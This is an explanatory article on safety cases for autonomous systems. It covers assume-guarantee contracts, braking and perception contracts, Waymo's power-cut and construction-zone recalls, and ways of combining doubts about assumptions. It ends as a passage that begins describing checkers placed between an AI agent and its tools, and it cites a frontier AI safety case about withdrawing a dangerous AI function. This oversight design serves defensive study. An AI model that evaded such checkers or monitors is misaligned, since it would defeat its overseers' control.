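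Suppose the fleet makes 300 full-braking stops in its first autumn. In two of them, both in the rain, the vehicle decelerates at only 3.6 and 3.4 m/s². Nobody is hurt and the collision count stays at zero, because in both cases the sensors happened to report the obstacle at 30 m. If they had reported it at 20 m, which the contract permits, the vehicle would have needed 20.9 m and 21.7 m to stop and would have hit the obstacle both times.

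The argument for the delivery vehicle now looks like this:

| Part of the argument | After the threshold is crossed |
|---|---|
| The controller satisfies its contract (proof) | Unchanged |
| The sensors report every obstacle at 20 m or more | Unchanged |
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² on every road in the delivery area | False |
| The vehicle stops before it reaches any obstacle | Unsupported, though not shown to be false |
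| Every claim that depends on this | Unsupported |

Before anyone repairs the argument, the company has to decide what the vehicles may do in the meantime. Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions ranging from lower speeds to closing parts of the map to grounding the fleet. The engineers also have to find the cause. If the two vehicles had worn pads, the mechanics need to change their routine, and the claim about good pads may stay in the argument.

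If the cause was the wet road, there are two obvious repairs. The company could withdraw the vehicles whenever it rains and add an indicator, such as minutes driven on a wet surface, to check that they stay off wet roads. Or the engineers could lower the assumed deceleration to 3 m/s² and reduce the top speed to 9 m/s. The vehicle would then travel 6.3 m before the brakes took hold and 13.5 m afterwards, a total of 19.8 m, which is just short enough for a stationary obstacle. The engineers would have to redo the proof, move the braking indicator's limit to 3 m/s², and run more braking tests in the rain, because two wet stops are weak evidence that the brakes always achieve at least 3 m/s².

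If all 300 stops had reached 4 m/s², the engineers still could not have concluded much. Even if 1% of stops fell below that threshold, a run of 300 would include none of them about one time in 20.

### Monitors on board

A safety performance indicator (SPI) informs engineers, who may take days to respond. A runtime monitor is a program in the vehicle that checks an assumption during driving and switches to a fallback if the assumption fails. Koopman and Kane distinguish the two because many SPI violations require no action by an individual vehicle, and some can be detected only in fleet-wide data.

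A brake monitor has to infer before an emergency stop how well the vehicle could brake, because measuring deceleration during the stop would be too late. It could perhaps use a rain sensor or detect wheels that slip during gentle stops. When it detects a wet road, it could limit the vehicle to 9 m/s. The vehicle then switches from a contract whose assumption has failed to one with a weaker assumption that still holds. If the rain sensor needs 5 s to respond, the vehicle covers 50 m with no guarantee before it switches.

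A monitor can only check what it can sense. One that senses grip through the wheels cannot detect a patch of oil before the wheels reach it. If the perception component fails to report a person lying in the road, a monitor that relies on the same component will treat the road as clear. The computers on the aircraft at Warsaw had the same difficulty in determining whether it had landed. A second, different sensor helps with some of these gaps, and people outside the vehicle can fill others. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must leave and may not enter, so the vehicles don't have to detect a hazard such as a gas leak round the corner.

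Even when a monitor detects the problem, the fallback can be wrong. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to Waymo's recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, as an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

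A fallback of stopping and waiting also depends on assumptions, for instance that nobody urgently needs the space and that help will come soon. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash in situations they could not handle, and got in the way of emergency services.

### The San Francisco power cut

Both of those assumptions failed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

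Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. For the first five hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at the junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

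The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help, as the commission defines them. It cautions that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the others, in at least 63 cases according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the fire that had caused the power cut. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars.)

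The assumption that failed was that staff would answer requests promptly, which they can do as long as the cars run into difficulty at different times. The power cut caused the same difficulty for hundreds of cars at once, much as one software fault stopped both of Ariane 5's navigation units. In a hypothetical example, 20 people who each take 30 seconds to deal with a request can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, waits are short. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and a car that joins it after half an hour will wait 15 minutes.

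So whether the assumption holds depends on the number of cars and staff, and an ODD made up of roads, weather and hours includes neither. Waymo acknowledged that it had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed to robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggested that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. A contract for a single car would have the same weakness unless its assumption about remote help stated how many other cars might be requesting it.

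Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert is effectively a leading indicator, and it would be an SPI if Waymo tied it to a claim such as "remote staff answer within 30 seconds". It is uncertain how much warning it would have given in December, because some lights were out from noon but the requests only surged at about five. Waymo can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there need to ask the staff less often. This is probably the more useful fix, because it weakens the assumption about the staff.

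### Closed lanes on the freeway

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A better monitor would help with the first problem but not the second, because in that case the car may have detected the cones and still driven between them.

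Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It began to return to the freeways on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when in doubt. Citing the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says that none of the eleven involved a collision or an injury. The update did not end such incidents, and outsiders cannot tell whether it made them rarer without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

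The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company also withdrew from freeways elsewhere, and the recall that followed covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. For now, the remedy is to exclude freeways from the cars' operational design domain (ODD). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they may return. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car who can take over.

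## What can a contract assume about a learned component?

The delivery vehicle's perception component would almost certainly contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit training examples. The component's contract guarantees that it reports every obstacle at 20 m or more. To prove this, engineers would need a formal statement of which camera images show an obstacle 20 m away, and nobody can write one. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) consider it impossible to formally describe all the images a camera might capture in a given situation.

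Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, for instance that slight changes to the pixels of a particular image barely affect the output. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for proving such properties now work on networks as large as those that vehicles use for perception and control. But each proof covers only a specified set of inputs, so a proof about images close to one photograph of a pedestrian does not apply to a photograph of a different pedestrian.

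The controller's proof can rely on a condition on the network's distance errors, without mentioning images. Suppose the controller brakes when the network estimates that an obstacle is 20 m away. Under the original contract the vehicle needs 17.5 m to stop, so it stops in time if the network overestimates the distance by no more than 2.5 m. This condition matters only near the braking point, because placing an obstacle at 80 m when it is at 60 m does no immediate harm. Engineers can therefore prove the rest of the system safe under this condition, then look for evidence that the network meets it.

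### A network that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such a condition for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and not turn more than 35° away from it.

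The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion, but not the camera or the network. They divided position and heading into three bands each, giving nine possible estimates. The modelled aircraft was safe when the estimates were perfect. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and adapted the weakest-assumption method described earlier to find which estimates could lead to a violation in each situation.

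For example, suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centre line and pointing more than about 12° further right. Only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: the correct one, one that wrongly places the aircraft near the centre, and one that wrongly has it pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet can therefore safely make either mistake here, but not both at once. A network that met every condition of this kind would keep the modelled aircraft safe, and Boeing has used the conditions to help decide what to require of the network.

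Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that the camera and network meet the conditions, so they proposed a runtime monitor that aborts the run at the first estimate that could lead to a violation. The aircraft's true position is unknown during taxiing, so the monitor uses a version of the assumption that mentions only the estimates. This version was a state machine with 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft had 99. With finer bands, which gave 303 possible estimates, the state machine had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute, while the model had 92,709 states. A model checker confirmed that the aircraft never broke either limit with the monitor running.

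The monitor does not need the true position because the modelled aircraft starts at a known place and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the commands alone determine where it is. If a gust pushed a real aircraft sideways, the monitor could approve estimates that steer it off the taxiway. The proof depends heavily on assumptions about wind, tyres and steering, although it no longer needs one about the network.

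The monitor may also abort too often to be useful. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and used the error rates to calculate the probability of an abort. This probability approached 1 as the run grew longer, although more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The error rates varied greatly with the aircraft's position. The network correctly classified 96% of images taken in the central band, but it placed 68% of those taken in the left-hand band in the centre. An aborted run also has to end somewhere safe, so the safety case needs a claim about what happens if the aircraft stops while crossing a runway.

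### Bounding the error region by region

The weakest assumption describes which errors the rest of the system can tolerate, regardless of which errors the network makes. Astorga and colleagues account for both with what they call a perception contract, a condition on pairs of true and estimated values. If a pair meets the condition, the controller can act on the estimate and still preserve the invariant used to prove the system safe. Engineers prove this mathematically, then test whether the network's estimates meet the condition.

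Their main example is a simulated electric vehicle that follows a 4 m wide lane at about 10 km/h using LaneNet, a lane-detection network. The invariant limits one number, √(d² + ψ²), where d is the vehicle's distance from the centre line in metres and ψ is the angle between its heading and the lane in radians. The original invariant required this number never to increase. A vehicle off to one side could still turn towards the line, as long as the increase in ψ did not outweigh the decrease in d. But the rule was too strict near the centre, where a tiny error can place the vehicle on the wrong side of the line and make it steer the wrong way. The researchers therefore let the number rise as long as it does not exceed 1.

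They collected 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values from simulated images and sorted them into 40 regions by distance and heading. For each region, a learning program proposed a contract that included all the network's safe estimates. A solver then searched for an estimate that the contract allowed but that would break the invariant. If it found one, the learning program proposed another contract. With the relaxed invariant and a range of speeds, the program found contracts for all 40 regions. Every training image had led to a safe action in 30 of these regions, but not in the other 10.

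One contract applies when the vehicle is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and pointing slightly towards it. In most cases it limits the heading error to 0.132 radians (7.6°), but only in the direction that would steer the vehicle further left. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, because doing so would require predicting the network's errors in each region.

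The researchers then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In the safe regions, the contracts for the relaxed invariant correctly classified more than 99.8% of estimates as safe or unsafe. In the other regions they classified 80% to 89% correctly, depending on which quantities the contract could use. Tests on a robot that follows rows of crops gave similar results, with 100% in the safe regions. These percentages measure how accurate the contracts are, and LaneNet's estimates may satisfy the contracts less often. The vehicle is unsafe with LaneNet because the network often fails when the vehicle is at the edge of the lane and facing outwards, and the controller then drives off the road.

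In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the method to find the lighting in which an aircraft can land by camera. They simulated approaches from 2.3 km away under different ambient light levels and sun angles. Their algorithm discarded lighting that caused large errors until it could prove that the aircraft stayed inside a safe corridor. It discarded some conditions with near-normal ambient light because sun glare hid the runway features that the network uses. In the discarded lighting, 8 of 10 simulated landings left the corridor, while all 30 in the remaining lighting stayed inside it.

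The proof requires every estimate to meet the contract, but Li and colleagues aimed for only 90% and measured 92.4% on about 40,000 samples. During the 30 successful landings, 29,590 of roughly 30,000 estimates met the contract, so an average of about 14 per landing violated it. Because of these violations, the proof did not guarantee that the landings would succeed.

More testing would not easily close this gap. To be 99.9% confident that the true rate is no more than one percentage point below the measured one, the researchers' formula requires

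ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples.

Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point would take 100 times as many, about 3.5 million. The contract would still have to include nearly all the network's errors while staying tight enough for the proof.

A perception contract can also help while the vehicle is moving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses one in reverse to infer which true states could have produced an estimate, and then corrects the estimate according to risk. If the delivery vehicle's camera reported an obstacle at 22 m and the contract allowed an error of 3 m, the true distance could be from 19 to 25 m. A cautious controller would act as if it were 19 m.

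### Combining proofs, tests and assumed claims

Because a network will sometimes fail, its supplier may prefer to guarantee its behaviour only with a stated probability. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the probability that a simulated run satisfies the contract, either because the guarantee holds or because an assumption fails. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence. A proof checked by the proof assistant Lean establishes a probability of 1. Simulated tests give a lower bound on the probability at a chosen level of confidence. Users can also enter their own probability and confidence level, based for instance on a manufacturer's specification.

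If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

For probabilities of 99% and 97%, this gives 96%. The formula is valid even if the failures are correlated, because it covers the worst case, in which they never happen on the same run. The confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence combine into one at 99.8%. Multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful if, for example, both come from measurements with the same faulty instrument.

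The tool's first case study is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee of accuracy. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median must be too, because it either equals one of their readings or lies between them. Vin and colleagues proved this. The proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, and they spent all their testing time on the other 65%.

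After eight hours of testing, the researchers could show that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method had passed after 15 minutes. In a second case study, of a drone flying along a wall, the bounds were 99.81% with the combined method and 99.61% with whole-system testing. The Lean proofs for the braking system took people significant time to write, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who writes them, so proofs may soon be the easiest evidence to produce for such an argument.

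The case studies contain little evidence about learned perception. The braking system's "camera" adds a small random error to the true distance instead of using a neural network to process images. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar and laser are accurate in good conditions and that the brakes have a 99% probability of slowing the car as required. They leave differences between the simulator and the real world to future work. ScenicProver records these premises in the assurance case it generates.

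### How errors combine over a run

A network's error rate per image does not determine how often the vehicle will crash. Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera takes ten pictures a second and the network misses a stationary obstacle in 1% of them. At 10 m/s, the network has three chances to detect the obstacle, at 20, 19 and 18 m. At 17 m it is too late to stop. If misses are independent, the probability of missing all three times is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over a trip with 50 obstacles, the probability of at least one collision is

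1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005%.

However, three pictures taken within 0.2 s look almost the same. A network that misses a grey bollard at dusk in the first picture will probably miss it in the next two. In the extreme case, it either detects an obstacle in all three pictures or misses it in all three. The vehicle then hits 1% of obstacles, and the probability of a collision during the trip is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. This is roughly 8,000 times the probability if misses were independent, with the same error rate per picture.

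Correlation between different obstacles has the opposite effect. If low sun makes the network miss everything on 1% of trips and it misses nothing on the others, only 1% of trips end in a collision.

| How misses are related | Chance of missing an obstacle in all three pictures | Chance of a collision on a trip with 50 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every picture | 0.0001% | 0.005% |
| Same result for all pictures of one obstacle | 1% | 39.5% |
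| Same result for the whole trip | 1% | 1% |

The third pattern is easy to miss in testing. Even if the testers choose 100 trips at random, they have a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, give a rule for combining errors over a series of segments. If each segment fails with probability at most ε, the probability of a failure somewhere in k segments is at most

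1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This requires that, whenever a segment ends without a failure, the likely positions of the aircraft or car again meet the condition under which the bound ε was proved. The segments need not be independent. But within a segment, the model draws a new error at every step, based only on the true state and the type of environment, so it would underestimate the danger of a smear on the lens that causes the same error for a whole minute.

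### Do the test data represent deployment?

Watson and colleagues also show how much an error rate can depend on the choice of images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues had replaced TaxiNet and its camera with a single probabilistic model based on images described as representative. Watson and colleagues split the images into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

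They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started centred and straight. The worst-case probability was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A model based on all the images together gave 30.7%, so a safety case that cited this figure would greatly overstate the risk in bright light and understate it in the dark.

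Engineers can split the data in this way only for conditions that somebody has thought to label. Astorga and colleagues trained their lane-following contracts on simulated roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, so the contracts' high accuracy isn't evidence of how they would perform at night or in snow. A statistical confidence level doesn't help, because it accounts only for the chance that samples from one distribution are unrepresentative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution they sampled from stays the same in deployment.

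That distribution depends on the controller as well as the weather. In the landing study, 92.4% of estimates met the contract on the aircraft positions the researchers sampled for training, but 98.6% did so along simulated landings. The difference helped in this case, but if engineers changed the delivery vehicle's steering so that it drove closer to parked cars, the camera would capture different images and the error rate could rise even with the same network.

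The delivery vehicle's safety case might claim that the images the network receives in service come from the same distribution as the test images. This is a residual assumption, since no component guarantees it. It is harder to check than the assumption about the brakes because no instrument measures a distribution of images. Engineers can choose test images at random from the fleet's own trips and compare measurable conditions, such as brightness and rainfall, between testing and service. This comparison would reveal that the vehicles are encountering more snow than they did in testing, but it might miss a newly popular scooter design.

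### Contracts around foundation models

Some vehicles and robots now use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. These models can describe a scene in words or choose a robot's next action. Contracts for them are harder to write because an output such as "a pedestrian is waiting to cross" cannot be compared with a measured distance.

Zheng and colleagues propose putting checks around a foundation model instead of proving the model correct. The model would turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and relations, which conventional software could check and use for planning. A contract would state what the model requires, such as a certain sensor quality, and what its output should contain, including a measure of uncertainty. The model would have to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. If a monitor detected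 a danger, it would hand control to a simpler, verified controller.

They stress that such contracts document assumptions and are not guarantees by themselves. Testers would set the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes, so the thresholds would again depend on how well the tests represent deployment. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested the complete design. Its most vulnerable part is probably the description of the scene. If the model leaves a child out of that description, neither the planner nor a monitor that relies on it can react to the child.

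## How much confidence does a proof add when its assumptions are in doubt?

Engineers can rarely be certain that a vehicle's brakes, cameras and surroundings will behave as a proof assumes. If they can estimate the probability that each assumption is false, they can use elementary probability to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the claim they wanted to prove is false.

### Adding up the doubts

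Doubt about a statement here means an assessor's judgement of the probability that the statement is false. A doubt of 0.03 about the assumption that the delivery vehicle's brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² means the assessor sees a 3% chance that the assumption is false, perhaps because someone overlooked a steep street. It does not mean that the brakes are too weak in 3% of stops.

Let C be the claim that the vehicle always stops before it reaches an obstacle. C follows from P, the statement that the controller really satisfies its contract, together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If C is false, at least one of these premises must be false too. The probability that at least one of several statements is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate doubts, so

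doubt(C) ≤ doubt(P) + doubt(A₁) + … + doubt(Aₙ).

In 1975 Adams and Levine gave an elementary theorem that in any valid deduction, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. The doubts need not be independent, because any overlap between them only makes the chance that at least one premise is false smaller than the sum.

Suppose the assessor has a doubt of 0.01 about the controller, because the proof checker or the compiler might be faulty, and a doubt of 0.03 about each of the three assumptions in the original braking contract. The table shows the bound for these figures and some alternatives.

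| Situation | Sum | Bound on doubt about C |
|---|---|---|
| Proof as it stands | 0.01 + 3 × 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Near-perfect proof | 0 + 3 × 0.03 | about 0.09 |
| Half the doubt about one assumption | 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.015 | 0.085 |
| Tests of the controller instead of a proof, leaving a doubt of 0.20 | 0.20 + 3 × 0.03 | 0.29 |

The proof was well worth having if the alternative was the case in the last row. But further work on it can remove at most 0.01, and a few days of braking tests in the rain might remove more.

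Testing has the same limit. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers a system that has handled 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the tests represent real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If there is a doubt of 0.01 about whether the tests are representative, the upper bound on doubt about the claim rises from 0.01 to almost 0.02. Further tests of the same kind cannot bring that bound below 0.01.

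### Why the sum is not an estimate

The four separate doubts allow a doubt about C of at most 0.10. Heavy rain could weaken the brakes and blind the sensors at once. If the three assumptions could fail only together, the chance of a false premise would be at most 0.04. If all four doubts were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.97³, or about 0.096. C can also be true when a premise is false, as on the damp road where the brakes deliver 3.6 m/s² and the vehicle still stops in time. The doubt about C could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, and halving one of the four doubts might change it by much less than 0.015.

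Without more information, the sum of the doubts in the individual assumptions is the best upper bound on the doubt that they all hold. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the claim that a particular ticket will lose has a doubt of 0.01. These doubts add up to 1, and the claim that every ticket will lose is certain to be false. A safety case with 100 assumptions, each 99% certain, could in principle also be certain to contain a false one, although its assumptions are unlikely to be related so that exactly one must be false.

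The sum limits the doubt about C only if C follows from the listed premises. If the engineers' model omits battery voltage, every premise can be true and the vehicle can still hit somebody. The assessor should therefore add a term for the possibility that the list is incomplete, which is the hardest number to justify.

### Assumptions that several claims share

A contract lists its assumptions, so engineers can trace each one to every claim that depends on it. Suppose the delivery company also claims that a remote operator can stop the vehicle in time with an emergency button that bypasses the controller. This claim depends on the same assumption about the brakes, with a doubt of 0.03, and on an assumption about the radio link, with a doubt of 0.02, so its total doubt is 0.05.

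If the safety case needs both claims, adding their bounds of 0.10 and 0.05 gives 0.15, but this counts the doubt about the brakes twice. Counting each premise once gives 0.12. Halving the doubt about the brakes would lower the bound for both claims, while halving the doubt about approaching obstacles would lower it only for the first. An engineer with time for one more investigation should probably examine the brakes.

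Now suppose the operator is a backup, so the vehicle is safe if either the controller or the operator can stop it. Weak brakes would defeat both, so the brakes alone could contribute 0.03 to the doubt, six times the 0.005 obtained by multiplying 0.10 by 0.05. The two navigation units on Ariane 5 had this kind of shared weakness because both ran the same software. A shared assumption is harder to spot in a safety case, because it may appear several levels down in two separate branches, possibly in different words.

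### Two arguments for one claim

Some standards ask for two different arguments for the same claim, typically a proof and tests, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. If two arguments each gave 90% confidence and were independent in Bloomfield and Littlewood's sense, together they would give 99%.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses how much two arguments support a claim when they are not independent. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument is a proof that the program meets its specification, and the other is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure. The proof is of little use if the specification is wrong, and the tests are of little use if the "oracle" that decides whether each result is correct is wrong. People often derive the oracle from the specification,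 so one mistake can undermine both arguments.

Their model cautiously assumes that any program will pass when checked against a wrong specification or a wrong oracle. In one example, the assessor's doubt about the specification is 0.20. After a successful proof and successful tests, the doubt about the claim is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 0.098 if the oracle always shares the specification's error. The second figure is about 450 times the first, although the evidence is the same.

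In another example, which seems more encouraging, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, the tests alone also leave 0.12, and together they leave 0.045, about three times what multiplication would give. This result also depends on a negative link between the doubts about specification and oracle, although Littlewood and Wright describe the link as positive. In the probabilities they print, the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, and only 38% of the time when the specification is right. If the link is made positive and equally strong, with the overall doubts about specification and oracle unchanged, their formula gives about 0.09, so the second argument adds rather little.

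A second argument can even reduce confidence. In an extreme example, successful tests alone give 99.96% confidence in the claim, and adding a successful proof lowers this to 96.7%. The assessor began almost certain that the specification was right but expected fewer than 1% of programs to be perfect. A successful proof is therefore a surprise, and a wrong specification would explain it. Doubt about the specification rises from 0.03% to 3.7%, which reduces confidence in the claim. Littlewood and Wright concede that real experts may not hold such beliefs. The example still shows why assessors should not assume that each new favorable result raises confidence, particularly when software does the arithmetic and nobody examines the reasons for the answer.

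### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Real safety cases can contain hundreds of claims, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence from the evidence up to the top claim. In the general approach described by Nešić (2021), an assessor treats a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a threshold.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques. They slightly changed the proposers' own examples and checked whether the results still made sense. For nine techniques, they found a case where the results did not. The other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and usefully vary.

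One of their test systems had 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable, the calculated support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the figure dropped to 0.08. With another technique, they reduced confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%, although somebody who completely distrusts the hazard list has no reason to be 86% sure that the system is safe.

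The proposers had little evidence that their techniques worked. They offered no empirical assessment for 10 of the 12, and the evidence for the other two was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify relying on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They wanted proponents to show, for a start, that different people applying a technique to the same argument would get similar answers.

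Adding up doubts does not hide a bad premise in this way. If the doubt about the hazard list is 0.999, the bound on doubt about safety is at least 0.999. The method can instead be too pessimistic, because many small doubts can push the bound to 1 even when the system is very probably safe.

### Residual doubts and the reply in defence of numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that a calculation should not decide whether an argument is acceptable. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first deal with the defeaters and check that each claim follows from the claims beneath it. They then write down the remaining doubts and judge them by likelihood and worst consequence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a doubt "significant" if it alone exceeds the acceptable level of risk, in which case engineers must deal with it. A "minor" doubt is acceptable alone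 but could add up with others. For example, ten undecided warnings from a code analysis tool might be tolerable, but not 100. A doubt is "negligible" if even many like it would not matter.

For the delivery vehicle, wet roads would clearly be a significant doubt, and an assessor could not excuse that doubt by pointing to a total of 0.10. The assessor still has to use judgement, but gives a reason that someone else can dispute.

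Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless defend numbers as a supplement, because words can mislead too. They cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, where decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways, though they also cite the Challenger disaster as a case where numbers misled people. They find numbers most useful when a project has to decide how much assurance each part deserves, given what that assurance costs.

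They used to recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences throughout an argument. They now advise against this for general use, because the resulting confidence falls as the argument grows and the calculation ignores why a claim has several subclaims. Their 2025 report gives a different rule for each reason. The choice of rule can affect the result more than the numbers used, as it does for the vehicle's four premises.

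| Rule | When it is appropriate | Confidence in C |
|---|---|---|
| Add the doubts | Every premise is needed, and nobody knows how the doubts are related | At least 0.90 |
| Multiply the confidences | Every premise is needed, and the doubts are independent | About 0.904 |
| Average the confidences | Each premise covers a separate, equally important set of circumstances | 0.975 |
| Multiply the doubts | Each premise supports the claim in a different way, and the doubts are independent | 0.9999997 |

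The proof depends on every assumption in the contract, so only the first two rows are suitable here. Using the last row would make a case with three doubtful assumptions look nearly certain.

When engineers know more about how the claims are related, they can justify more confidence than the bound gives. Bloomfield and Rushby rework an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, in which a company must take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system, and the estimated confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 1, so the bound on confidence is zero. But each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the confidence in all three steps is the product of the estimates, 22%.

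Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that their reviewers would reject an argument with one very weak claim before anyone calculated anything. They also multiply the result by the confidence that the list of hazards is complete. With 90% confidence in the claims about individual hazards and 0.1% in the list, confidence in safety comes to 0.09% instead of 86%. This deals convincingly with the hazard list, but the answer about weak claims is less convincing because it depends on reviewers noticing them. The two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study mostly found different faults in the same arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples but have not yet shown that separate teams would reach similar figures.

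Rough numbers can still help to compare options. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the risk when an argument is right with the risk when it is wrong, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a collision on one trip in a million if all the premises hold, and on one in 1,000 if any of them is false. With a 0.10 chance of a false premise, the overall risk is

0.90 × 0.000001 + 0.10 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

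or about one trip in 10,000. Making the vehicle ten times safer on the roads that the proof covers would reduce this by less than 1%. Lowering the chance of a false premise to 0.085 would reduce it by about 15%. The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess, but the second option remains better even if the true figure is one in 10,000. At one in 100,000, the first would be better.

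## Can contracts bound what an AI agent does?

Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will do what its users want, so a safety case for an AI agent has no equivalent of the verified braking controller. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that send an email, book a hotel or pay a bill. Engineers can instead put a checker between the model and its tools. A contract then covers what the agent does through those tools, so the safety case needs no claim about how the model reasons.

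### Contracts over sequences of tool calls

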